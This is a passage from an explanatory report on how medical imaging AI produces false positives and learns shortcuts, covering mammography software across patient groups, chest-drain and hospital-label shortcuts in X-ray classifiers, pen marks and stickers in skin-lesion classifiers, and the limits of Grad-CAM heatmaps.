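| Case | Asian | White | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| Case | Age 41–50 | Age 51–60 | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) |
| Case | Age 71–80 | Age 51–60 | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) |
| Risk | Black | White | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) |
| Risk | Age 61–70 | Age 51–60 | 3.5 (2.4–5.1) |
| Risk | Extremely dense breasts | Fatty breasts | 2.8 (1.3–5.8) |

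An odds ratio of 1.5 means the share of women with a false positive rises by less than 50%. If 17% of white women had one, their odds would be 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.20. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 and converting back to a percentage gives about 24% for Black women.

The risk score is harder to judge than the case score because a woman can be at high risk and stay healthy. A positive risk score followed by two cancer-free years is not necessarily an error. Age and dense breasts both raise the risk of breast cancer, so a good risk score should be higher in older women and in women with dense breasts, and part of the 3.5 and the 2.8 may reflect correct estimates. The case score concerns the present image and gives clearer evidence of error. The two scores are easy to confuse, and Diagnostic Imaging's article lists the 3.5 under the case score.

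### What triggers the false positives

RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) includes one of the study's false positives, the mammogram of a 59-year-old Black woman. The software marked a single finding, calcium in the walls of blood vessels. It scored that finding at 90 and the whole exam at 96.

Zeng and colleagues found in their review that studies seldom report what triggers such errors. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) does report this. The researchers ran two models, a commercial product from Lunit and a research model from the Norwegian Computing Center, on about 130,000 screening mammograms from Østfold Hospital in Norway. They picked 240 exams that both models scored in their top 5%, 120 from women without cancer and 120 from women whose cancer was found at screening. The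 women without cancer then had two more negative screening rounds, giving up to six years of follow-up. Two breast radiologists described what the models had marked.

In the women without cancer, calcifications (specks of calcium) with no other abnormality made up 72% of what Lunit's model marked and 68% of what the research model marked. They made up only 25% of the cancers. Spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from them, made up 29% of the cancers and none of the false positives.

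The calcifications in the false positives and the cancers also differed in shape. About three quarters of those in the false positives were amorphous, meaning too small or hazy to have a clear shape. Only about 15% were of typically benign kinds, such as calcium in blood vessels. The most common type in the cancers was fine pleomorphic, meaning specks of varying shape. It made up 38% of the calcifications in the cancers and about 1% in the false positives.

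This evidence suggests that the vessel calcium at Duke was an unusually easy case, and that most high-scoring false positives involve specks a radiologist would have to look at carefully. But earlier studies had found that typically benign calcifications were the most common kind. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because they required high scores from both models. They also included only cancer-free exams that both screening radiologists had called normal, which excludes false positives that also misled a radiologist.

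Some forms of calcification are a real sign of cancer, so calcification is not a spurious feature. Ignoring amorphous calcifications would have removed 67 of the 120 false positives from Lunit's model, but it would also have discarded evidence for 10 of the 120 cancers. The software has to learn which calcifications are harmless, for instance from training images with more detailed labels.

Earlier mammograms can help, since a finding that has not changed for years is less worrying. The two radiologists rated 93% of the cancer-free exams as normal when they had earlier images for comparison, but only 58% when they did not, even though they knew that none of the women had cancer. Neither model could compare an exam with earlier images.

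It is less clear that software would benefit as much from earlier scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis exams in which adding earlier scans did not significantly change the area under the ROC curve. That area summarizes performance across all thresholds, so specificity could still have improved at the threshold a clinic uses.

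Mammography software can wrongly flag biopsy clips, the small metal or gel markers that doctors leave in the breast to show where they took a tissue sample. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 women screened with ScreenPoint's Transpara at Johns Hopkins, a US academic hospital. Transpara scores exams from 1 to 98 and labels them low, intermediate (from 43) or elevated (from 75). The paper shows three false positives in which the software marked a gel clip with a score of 70, a metal clip with 72, and a stable scar from the removal of a lump with 53.

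A clip is never itself a sign of cancer. As with the pacemaker in Sheffield, the software may mark it because it looks like a tumour (gel clips resemble small masses) or because clips are spuriously correlated with cancer in the training data, which could happen if some of the cancer images were taken after the biopsy. Ambinder and colleagues could not determine the cause. The software doesn't mark every clip. In another printed exam, it marked a cancer but not a clip.

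In either case, the software could safely ignore the clip. Developers could test whether it does by erasing the clip from the image and comparing the scores. Ignoring a scar would be riskier, because a tumour can return at the site of an operation. Ambinder and colleagues suggest training the software on more exams from women with earlier surgery or clips, and having it compare new exams with old ones.

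As in Sheffield, marks on harmless findings can also hide the fact that the software missed a cancer. Transpara marks at most two findings per view, so a clip and a scar could use up both marks. Eighteen cancers were found after a negative screening result. The software had given 10 of those screening exams an intermediate or elevated score, but in 7 of the 10 it had marked a different part of the breast from the one with the cancer.

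### Groups hidden in the average

Overall specificity is the average of each group's specificity, weighted by its number of normal scans, so a large group can hide poor results in a small one. The figures below come from Ambinder and colleagues, except for the last column, which adds up the other three. Only elevated scores count as positive.

| | No surgery or clip | Earlier surgery | Clip only | All women |
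|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer | 19,123 | 2,626 | 2,473 | 24,222 |
| False positives | 514 | 156 | 154 | 824 |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| PPV | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Overall specificity was less than one percentage point below that for women with neither surgery nor clips, but the false positive rate was more than twice as high in women with surgery or clips as in women with neither. Women with surgery or clips made up 21% of the women without cancer but had 38% of the false positives. Their PPV was less than half that of women with neither, although cancer was about equally common in all three groups, at roughly 8 per 1,000.

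If intermediate scores also count as positive, the false-positive rate rises to 36% in women with neither surgery nor clips and to 48% in each of the other two groups. Sensitivity at that threshold was 90% to 92% in all three groups, but the two smaller groups had only 21 and 20 cancers, so this is weak evidence that the software detects cancer equally well in all of them.

A difference between groups does not prove that the model uses the characteristic that defines them. Suppose that software flags 60% of healthy women with calcium in their blood vessels and 10% of those without, whatever their age. If 10% of younger women and 30% of older women have such calcium, then it flags

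younger women: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

older women: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

These shares are invented, but they give an odds ratio of 1.9, the same as Nguyen and colleagues found for the case scores of women aged 71 to 80. The software in the example does not use age.

The regression at Duke included race, age and density but not calcifications or earlier surgery, so it cannot rule out this kind of explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the software responds to age-related changes in the breast, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The higher odds for Black women could come from differences in harmless findings, or from training data with too few Black women. A model might also infer race from the image, as networks can with chest X-rays. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare women of different races or ages who have the same findings.

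The groups at Johns Hopkins also differed in age. Women with earlier surgery were 68 on average, against 60 for women with neither surgery nor clips, so age may account for some of their extra false positives. Age is unlikely to be the main cause, because women with only a clip had just as many and were 62 on average. Within both groups, women with false positives tended to be older and were less often white. This last result is somewhat uncertain because the paper reports 202 and 192 false positives in that comparison but 156 and 154 in its main results.

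Studies disagree about how breast density affects false positives. In Norway, 11% of the high-scoring women without cancer had extremely dense breasts, compared with 3% of those with cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are less accurate in dense breasts, but calculating a false-positive rate would require comparing the high-scoring women without cancer with cancer-free women whose scores were low. In a Korean study, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (2024), the software's specificity was 96.1% for non-dense breasts and 93.6% for heterogeneously dense ones. The radiologists' specificity fell further, from 86.5% to 77.9%. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study by Shahrvini and colleagues in which 24% of the false positives raised only by the software were in women with dense breasts, compared with 57% of those raised only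 by radiologists. Density seems to cause false positives for software, but probably fewer than for radiologists.

Differences by race may also depend on the product and the population. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service and found no systematic demographic disparities. The software's specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the first radiologist to read each exam.

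A hospital that finds more false positives in one group could raise the threshold for that group. But it would need to know how many cancers the higher threshold would miss, which it cannot learn from a sample of healthy women. In the RSNA release, Nguyen advises hospitals to know which patients they serve and to ask vendors about the age and ethnic mix of their training data. US regulators do not require makers to validate their software on diverse data. NCI's *Evaluating Diversity in an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model for Breast Cancer* reports that the Duke team is working with the developer to find out why performance differs.

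### What happens when radiologists use the software

A false mark on a mammogram harms a woman mainly if a radiologist acts on it and recalls her for more tests. Sweden's MASAI trial measured how often that happens. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each exam, or to screening with Transpara software. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read exams with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the numbers of recalls and cancers used to calculate the last two rows.

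| | With software | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |

The radiologists with software found 76 more cancers and recalled only 7 more women without cancer. They also did 44% fewer readings. The ratio of false-positive rates was 1.01 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.11), so the software could still raise the rate by about a tenth. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues later added the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

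This is consistent with the 83% at Duke because the Duke figure describes one product's output alone, while the Swedish figure describes the decisions of radiologists who could overrule a different product. Zeng and colleagues pooled studies of Transpara working alone and found that it falsely flagged 10.8% of all exams at a high threshold and 71.8% at a low one. The Swedish radiologists evidently dismissed many marks on healthy women.

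In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists at 12 sites chose for themselves whether to use the software. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with it, compared with 38.3 recalls and 5.7 cancers without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025). Subtracting the cancers leaves 30.7 false-positive recalls per 1,000 with the software and 32.6 without it. The radiologists' choice of when to use the software may have affected this comparison. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports, for example, that 36.4% of women in the software group had dense breasts, compared with 31.4% in the control group.

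In Denmark, the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63% after the software was introduced, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) also covers a Spanish programme in which recalls rose by 13%. Across six studies, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues estimate that recalls were 0.95 times as frequent with software as without, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.12. They attribute the variation to the choice of threshold and to how each programme settles disagreements between software and radiologist.

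These trials provide little information about the groups with more false positives. MASAI's final analysis breaks sensitivity down by age and breast density but reports specificity only for all women together. Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and found none with an advance plan to report performance by ethnicity. The British EDITH trial is about to begin recruiting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*.

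False marks can do harm even when radiologists dismiss them, because they make correct marks easier to dismiss. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists saw the software's output as they read the exams. In three of the 18 cases with a later cancer, the software had marked the right spot, but the radiologist did not recall the woman. All three exams had intermediate scores, as did about 35% of the exams without cancer.

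The threshold also needs checking after a programme has adopted the software. Ciurescu and colleagues report that the recall rate was 48.3% when a British programme used a vendor's preset threshold. Adjusting the threshold locally lowered the rate to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each version of the machine software.

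## Classifiers that learned chest drains, pen marks and hospital labels

At Johns Hopkins, nobody could tell whether the mammography software marked biopsy clips because they look like tumours or because clips were correlated with cancer in its training data. The question is easier to answer for chest drains, the tubes that let out the air around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Drains are visible on X-rays, so researchers can compare a model's performance on films with and without them.

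### How a drain becomes evidence of disease

In a hypothetical example, a hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays to train a classifier, and 10% of them show a collapsed lung. A drain appears on 90% of those X-rays because doctors had already treated most of the patients. It also appears on 5% of the other X-rays, mostly from patients whose lung has healed.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Share with a collapsed lung |
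|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| No drain | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual loss takes the probability that the network gave to the correct label of each film, and averages the negative logarithms. A network that has learned nothing about the images does best by scoring every film at 0.10, the overall share of collapsed lungs:

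loss = −(0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9) ≈ 0.33

If the network learns to detect only the drain, its best scores are 0.67 for films with a drain and 0.012 for films without one. The loss then falls by more than half, to about 0.14. The loss contains no term that separates a sign of disease from a sign of treatment.

At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier would have a respectable sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%. But its false positives would be the 45 patients with a drain and no collapsed lung, and it would miss all 10 patients whose collapsed lung nobody had treated yet.

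Real networks usually learn something about the lung as well. That makes the errors less extreme, but the drain still shifts the score. If the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether the lung has collapsed, the odds multiply:

odds of collapse = prior odds × ratio for the lung × ratio for the drain

Each ratio is a feature's frequency on films with a collapsed lung divided by its frequency on films without one. The prior odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9. The ratio for a drain is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and the ratio for the absence of one is 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105. Suppose a film shows a faint line that might be the edge of a collapsed lung, and such lines are 20 times as common when the lung has collapsed.

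with a drain: 1/9 × 20 × 18 = 40, a probability of 98%

without a drain: 1/9 × 20 × 0.105 ≈ 0.23, a probability of 19%

The same line leads to a positive call in the treated patient and a negative call in the untreated one. In a patient with a drain, even a skin fold that is twice as common with a collapsed lung as without one would bring the probability of collapse to 80%.

These probabilities are correct for the hospital's own films. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe this as the normal result of training, in which the network fits its scores to the share of diseased films among those with drains and among those without. But a drain goes in after a doctor has found the collapsed lung, so it only gives the software information the doctor already had.

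### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet, a well-known model trained on the 112,120 chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the test films for drains to check. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

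Two other groups made similar comparisons. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained their networks on Stanford X-rays and tested them on films from Stanford and the NIH. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested several algorithms on 3,062 films taken at a Munich hospital with patients lying on their backs. The table gives the result for Algorithm 1, a prototype trained on the NIH films.

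| Test films | AUC with a drain | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Stanford (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| NIH (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Munich (Rueckel and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

All four rows show a gap in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report an overall AUC of 0.87 and a drain on 80% of the collapsed lungs. If they had compared the collapsed lungs with and without drains against the same normal films, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, about 0.91. They also report a PPV of 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Part of that difference would arise even if the classifier used no shortcut, because a collapsed lung is rarer among films without a drain.

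In the Munich data, lung collapses were similar in size in patients with and without drains. Rueckel and colleagues measured the gap between lung and chest wall, and it was under 1 cm in 40% of the patients with a drain and 41% of those without. The larger sizes were also spread similarly. This is evidence against the objection that doctors put drains into the patients with the largest collapses, which are the easiest to see.

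The Munich study could also test for false positives in people whose lung had healed. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues could test only for missed patients, because they used only normal films without drains. In Munich, 12.7% of the films without a collapsed lung showed a drain, compared with 74.9% of those with a collapse on one side. Rueckel and colleagues could therefore compare untreated patients with a collapsed lung to people who had a drain but no collapse. Algorithm 1 could not tell these two groups apart at all, whatever the size of the collapse. When they instead compared patients who had both a collapse and a drain to people who had neither, its AUC rose to as much as 0.856, depending on the size of the collapse.

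A rule that called films with a drain positive and all others negative would have had an AUC of about 0.81 on the Munich films, while Algorithm 1 reached 0.726. A good overall AUC therefore proves little in such a dataset, although Algorithm 1's lower score also shows that it was not simply detecting drains.

Some apparent false positives in people with chest drains may be correct. Rueckel and colleagues point out that a little air can remain around the lung without being visible on the X-ray, in which case the label "no collapsed lung" is wrong.

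More training data of the same kind helped little. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 films to 24,000, the gap at Stanford shrank only from 10 to 8 percentage points. The model's design may matter more. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) report comparable performance with and without drains for a system that outlines the lungs and then examines small patches of them, so a classifier trained on films with drains need not depend on the drains.

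### Hospital labels and the COVID-19 classifiers

Chest drains are at least related to collapsed lungs, but networks have also learned from the lettering on the film. In a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, the radiology researcher John Zech made heatmaps for a network trained on the NIH films. On a film with an enlarged heart, the network correctly gave weight to the heart, but also to the word "PORTABLE" in the corner and the metal letter marking the patient's left side.

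Technicians bring a portable machine to patients too sick to leave their beds, so the word "portable" on a film predicts disease. On one film with signs of pneumonia in the upper right lung, the heatmap showed those signs counting *against* pneumonia. The film still ranked above 88% of the others because of the label, the side marker and the edges of the image. By the same logic, a bedside patient with clear lungs gets a higher score than the lungs justify.

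Heatmaps alone are weak evidence, since some highlight a tag that the network does not use. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) also ran an experiment that did not depend on heatmaps, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. When they pooled the films of two systems with very different rates of pneumonia, the network learned to recognise which system a film came from, and this improved its results on the pooled data. According to the blog post, the improvement did not carry over to the third system.

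In 2020, many researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had few images of the new disease, so they took all their COVID-19 films from one collection and all their films without COVID-19 from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the typeface of the markers or the way technicians positioned patients, then predicted the label perfectly. The two cells in the table above that contradict the shortcut were empty. Training on such data does not favor the lungs over these differences, and adding more films from the same two collections does not change that.

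Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington examined such classifiers in a 2021 paper. They trained networks as the published papers described, then tested them on films from the same collections that had not been used in training and on films from elsewhere. The networks did well on films from the same collections. Their accuracy fell by half on the outside films, according to the university's Allen School (2021), which does not specify the measure.

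A drop like that shows that something does not transfer, but not what it is. The researchers looked for the cause in three ways:

- Their heatmaps highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm, sometimes in addition to the lungs and sometimes in place of them.
- They trained other networks to alter films without COVID-19 until they resembled films with it, and the reverse. The altered films usually fooled the classifiers.
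- They took pairs of films, one with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the text markers. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the classifiers' performance depended on these markers.

The swap is the most convincing of the three because the lungs stay the same and only the text changes.

The researchers also trained networks on a second dataset, whose films came from a single region. They expected fewer differences between its positive and negative films, yet performance on outside films dropped about as much. Changing the network's architecture had little effect on performance, but changing the data had a large effect. According to Physics World, Janizek advises that every hospital in a study should contribute films both with and without the disease.

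The models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Pen marks and coloured patches beside moles

Surgeons often draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole before removing it, so a photograph with ink is more likely to show melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether the ink affected a network that had been trained on more than 120,000 close-up skin images and that European regulators had approved as a medical device.

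The team photographed 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, before and after drawing beside them with violet surgical ink. They then cropped the marked images to show only the mole.

| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| False positives (of 107) | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Comparing the same moles with and without ink gives stronger evidence than comparing patients with and without drains, because each mole serves as its own control. The ink alone more than tripled the false positives, but the change in sensitivity amounts to a single melanoma.

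The AUC barely changed, while specificity nearly halved. Ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so their ranking stayed much the same, but many benign moles crossed the classification threshold. Reporting only the AUC would have made the ink seem almost harmless.

The network also did better on cropped images than on images that had never had ink on them. Something else in the surroundings may have misled it, or it may work better when the mole fills the frame. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common among the melanomas in the training images.

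The same team later laid scale bars over skin images and found a similar effect to that of ink. According to an abstract in Physician's Weekly, four of the bars reduced the network's specificity (the share of benign moles it correctly classifies as benign) to between 0% and 43.9%, without significantly changing its sensitivity.

A shortcut can also bias a classifier towards a benign diagnosis. The ISIC archive, a public collection that many researchers use to train skin classifiers, contains images with an oval coloured sticker beside the mole. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found these stickers in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A network trained on these images can learn to treat the sticker as evidence that a mole is benign.

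Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network on the archive and then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% (320 cancers recognised) to 19.1% (69 recognised). To check that the patches had not covered something important, the researchers filled the same areas with artificial skin instead, and the scores hardly changed.

Nauta and colleagues also did the reverse and painted skin over the patches in benign images. Specificity on those images fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, so the network had used the patches but could still correctly classify most of these moles without them. On benign images that had never had a patch, specificity was only 53.7%. They think the patches may have appeared beside moles that were easier to recognise as benign.

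*Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (2021) used a statistical test to show the same weakness in two other skin classifiers, both state-of-the-art. Both used the coloured patches and the patient's age and skin colour, but they also used some of the features dermatologists look for, such as asymmetry and an irregular border.

### Why a test set from the same source hides the shortcut

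Developers normally set aside a random part of their data, often a fifth, and test the finished model on it. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training images. It cannot catch a shortcut, because a random split gives both parts the same share of drains among the collapsed lungs and the same share among the rest. The classifier that detects only drains shows how misleading the result can be:

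| Films in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the same source | 90% | 95% |
| Only films without a drain | 0% | 100% |
| Only films with a drain | 100% | 0% |

The first row is a weighted average of the other two, as with the groups of women at Johns Hopkins. In both columns, the shortcut works well for the much larger group. Of the collapsed lungs, 90% have a drain, and 95% of the normal films show none.

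The coloured patches had the same effect on real data. Nauta and colleagues measured a specificity of 75.0% on their full test set, which came from the same archive as the training images, but 53.7% when they left out the images with patches. A clinic that does not use the patches should expect the lower figure, which it could not have predicted from the first result alone.

A larger test set from the same source gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Films from another hospital are a better test, because a local typeface or side marker is unlikely to be linked to the same diagnosis there. DeGrave and colleagues used such films to expose the COVID-19 classifiers' shortcuts. But some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains and technicians take portable machines to the sickest patients. A model that relies on either could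 do well at a new hospital and still fail on untreated patients, or on patients with healthy lungs who are X-rayed at the bedside.

A poor result elsewhere is also ambiguous, because a different X-ray machine can shift the scores and make a threshold wrong even if the classifier learned no shortcut. Finding the cause requires testing the groups separately or changing only the suspected feature in the image, as was done with the ink and the stickers.

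### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Newer kinds of model have the same problem with chest drains. Many now start from a network that learned to match X-rays with the text of radiologists' reports, an approach called CLIP after the model that made it popular. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, and all six did worse on collapsed lungs without a drain than on those with one.

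Kina and Petersen put together training sets in which 75% of the films with a collapsed lung showed a drain and 75% of the other films did not, a weaker link than in the Munich hospital's data. A standard network trained on Stanford films had an AUC of 0.995 on test films where the presence of a drain matched the diagnosis. When the test instead compared patients with an untreated collapsed lung to patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung, the AUC was 0.226, far worse than guessing. The network scored the patient without a collapsed lung higher in about 77% of such pairs.

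Kina and Petersen also tried two foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of medical images. They left these models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. The AUC still fell, from 0.89 to 0.57 for one and from 0.90 to 0.64 for the other. These drops are smaller than the standard network's, but they mean that a hospital can introduce a shortcut with its own few thousand films even when it builds its classifier on a ready-made model.

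The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in practice. The Stanford dataset has no drain labels, so the researchers used another network to label the films and kept only those it labelled with the highest confidence. The drains in these films were therefore unusually easy to see. The test set was also small, at 100 films.

One result from August 2026 looks more reassuring. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, one of the six models Sourget and colleagues had tested. On NIH films, the AUC was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than in the earlier studies.

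But Pedersen and colleagues sorted the normal films by drain as well, so they compared collapsed lungs that had a drain with normal films that also had one. Within such a group, the drain can't help distinguish collapsed lungs from normal ones. The hypothetical classifier that detects only drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in both groups, and therefore no gap. A better clue is whether the AUC for all films together is higher than in both groups, since a drain can help only when films with and without drains are mixed. The AUC for all films was 0.839, which was not higher than in both groups.

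Even this shows little, because the drain labels are doubtful. A network labelled the normal films and reported a drain on 46% of them. If that were true, drains would be almost as common without a collapsed lung as with one (63%), and relying on them would hardly help a model on this test. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the images themselves and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain".

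All these studies could look for drains because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had noticed them in 2019, whereas two papers from 2026 address features that nobody has noticed. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard check, which compares results across recorded categories such as age or sex, cannot find a failure caused by something the records omit. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the categories available to developers often do not match the groups in which models fail. For example, the NIH dataset does not record which films came from a portable machine, so Zech could see the word "PORTABLE" highlighted on individual films but could not measure how strongly portable films were linked to each disease.

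## What a heatmap shows when there is nothing to find

Zech's heatmaps highlighted the word "PORTABLE" on X-rays of sick patients. Software can also produce a heatmap for a healthy scan, such as a brain scan that a classifier has correctly labelled "no tumour". The heatmap will usually have a bright spot somewhere, and a doctor may wonder whether it marks something abnormal. Often the spot is only a result of how the software calculates and displays the map.

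### How Grad-CAM produces a bright spot

The network that Chapagai and colleagues trained turns an X-ray into a grid of 10 × 10 cells, with 1,024 numbers per cell. Let Aₖ(i) be the number for pattern k in cell i. To make a Grad-CAM heatmap, a user first chooses the answer to explain, such as "tumour". The software takes the network's sum z for that answer, before the conversion to a score between 0 and 1. It then calculates the gradient of z for every number in the grid, which is the rate at which z would rise if that number rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the 100 cells gives one weight per pattern:

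αₖ = (1/100) × the sum over all cells i of ∂z/∂Aₖ(i)

Next, the software adds up the weighted numbers in each cell and replaces any negative total with zero:

L(i) = max(0, α₁A₁(i) + α₂A₂(i) + … + α₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄(i))

Finally, it divides all 100 values by the largest, enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, often from blue for 0 to red for 1.

In this network, z depends only on each pattern's average over the grid, so αₖ is wₖ/100. Each of the 100 totals is therefore one cell's contribution to z, and before the software removes the negative totals, all 100 add up to z − b. If b is near zero, a low score means the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones, but Grad-CAM discards the negative ones.

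The invented example below has only four cells, and b is zero.

| | Normal scan | Scan with a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the four cells | 0.02, −1.50, −0.80, −0.72 | 2.00, 0.50, −0.30, 0.80 |
| Sum (z) | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| Score for "tumour" | 5% | 95% |
| Negative values set to zero | 0.02, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00, 0.50, 0, 0.80 |
| Divided by the peak | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.40 |

The peak on the tumour scan is a hundred times as high as the one on the normal scan, but both appear in the same red. On the normal scan, the red cell contributed 0.02 towards a tumour, while the other three cells contributed 3.02 against a tumour.

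Some software instead subtracts the lowest value and then divides by the range; *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the formula. Applied to the four original contributions of the normal scan, this method would give the last two cells values of 0.46 and 0.51. They would appear in a colour from the middle of the scale, although both counted against a tumour.

Software has to rescale the raw values because they have no fixed range, but it could use the same scale for every image. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) did this with examples from five types of medical imaging, and the heatmaps faded as the model's confidence in disease fell, while ordinary Grad-CAM maps did not. In the example above, dividing both maps by 2.0 would give the normal scan a peak of 0.01, too faint to see.

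A common scale works only if the raw values reflect the strength of the evidence, and they may not. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found that raw Grad-CAM values are often very close to zero. This can happen if a program takes the gradient of the final score instead of z, which multiplies every gradient by score × (1 − score). That factor is about 0.05 at a score of 95% but only 0.001 at 99.9%, so the map can be faintest when the model's confidence is highest.

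A heatmap also depends on which answer it is calculated for. *Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, describes it as working for any target concept, so software can calculate a map for "tumour" even when the model's answer was "no tumour". That map shows which part of the image raised the tumour score the most, and nearly every image has such a part. The map is blank only if no cell in its grid made a positive contribution.

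The position of the spot is also imprecise. A chest X-ray covers roughly 40 cm of the patient, so each of the ten cells across is about 4 cm wide, larger than any lung nodule. Enlarging the map blurs the cells into a smooth patch, which can make the map look more detailed than it is. A patch near the edge of the film may cover a rib, some lung and part of a hospital label.

In some networks, Grad-CAM can highlight a place that lowered the score. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* traces this to the averaging of the gradients. Suppose a pattern raises the disease score in the upper half of an image, with a gradient of 3, and lowers it in the lower half, with a gradient of −1. The average is 1, so Grad-CAM treats the pattern as evidence for disease in both halves. The paper instead uses HiResCAM, which multiplies each number by its own gradient without averaging.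 The paper proves that, for its type of network, HiResCAM maps show the locations the model used. Chapagai and colleagues' network does not have this problem, since its gradient for a pattern is the same in every cell.

### Most tests used diseased scans

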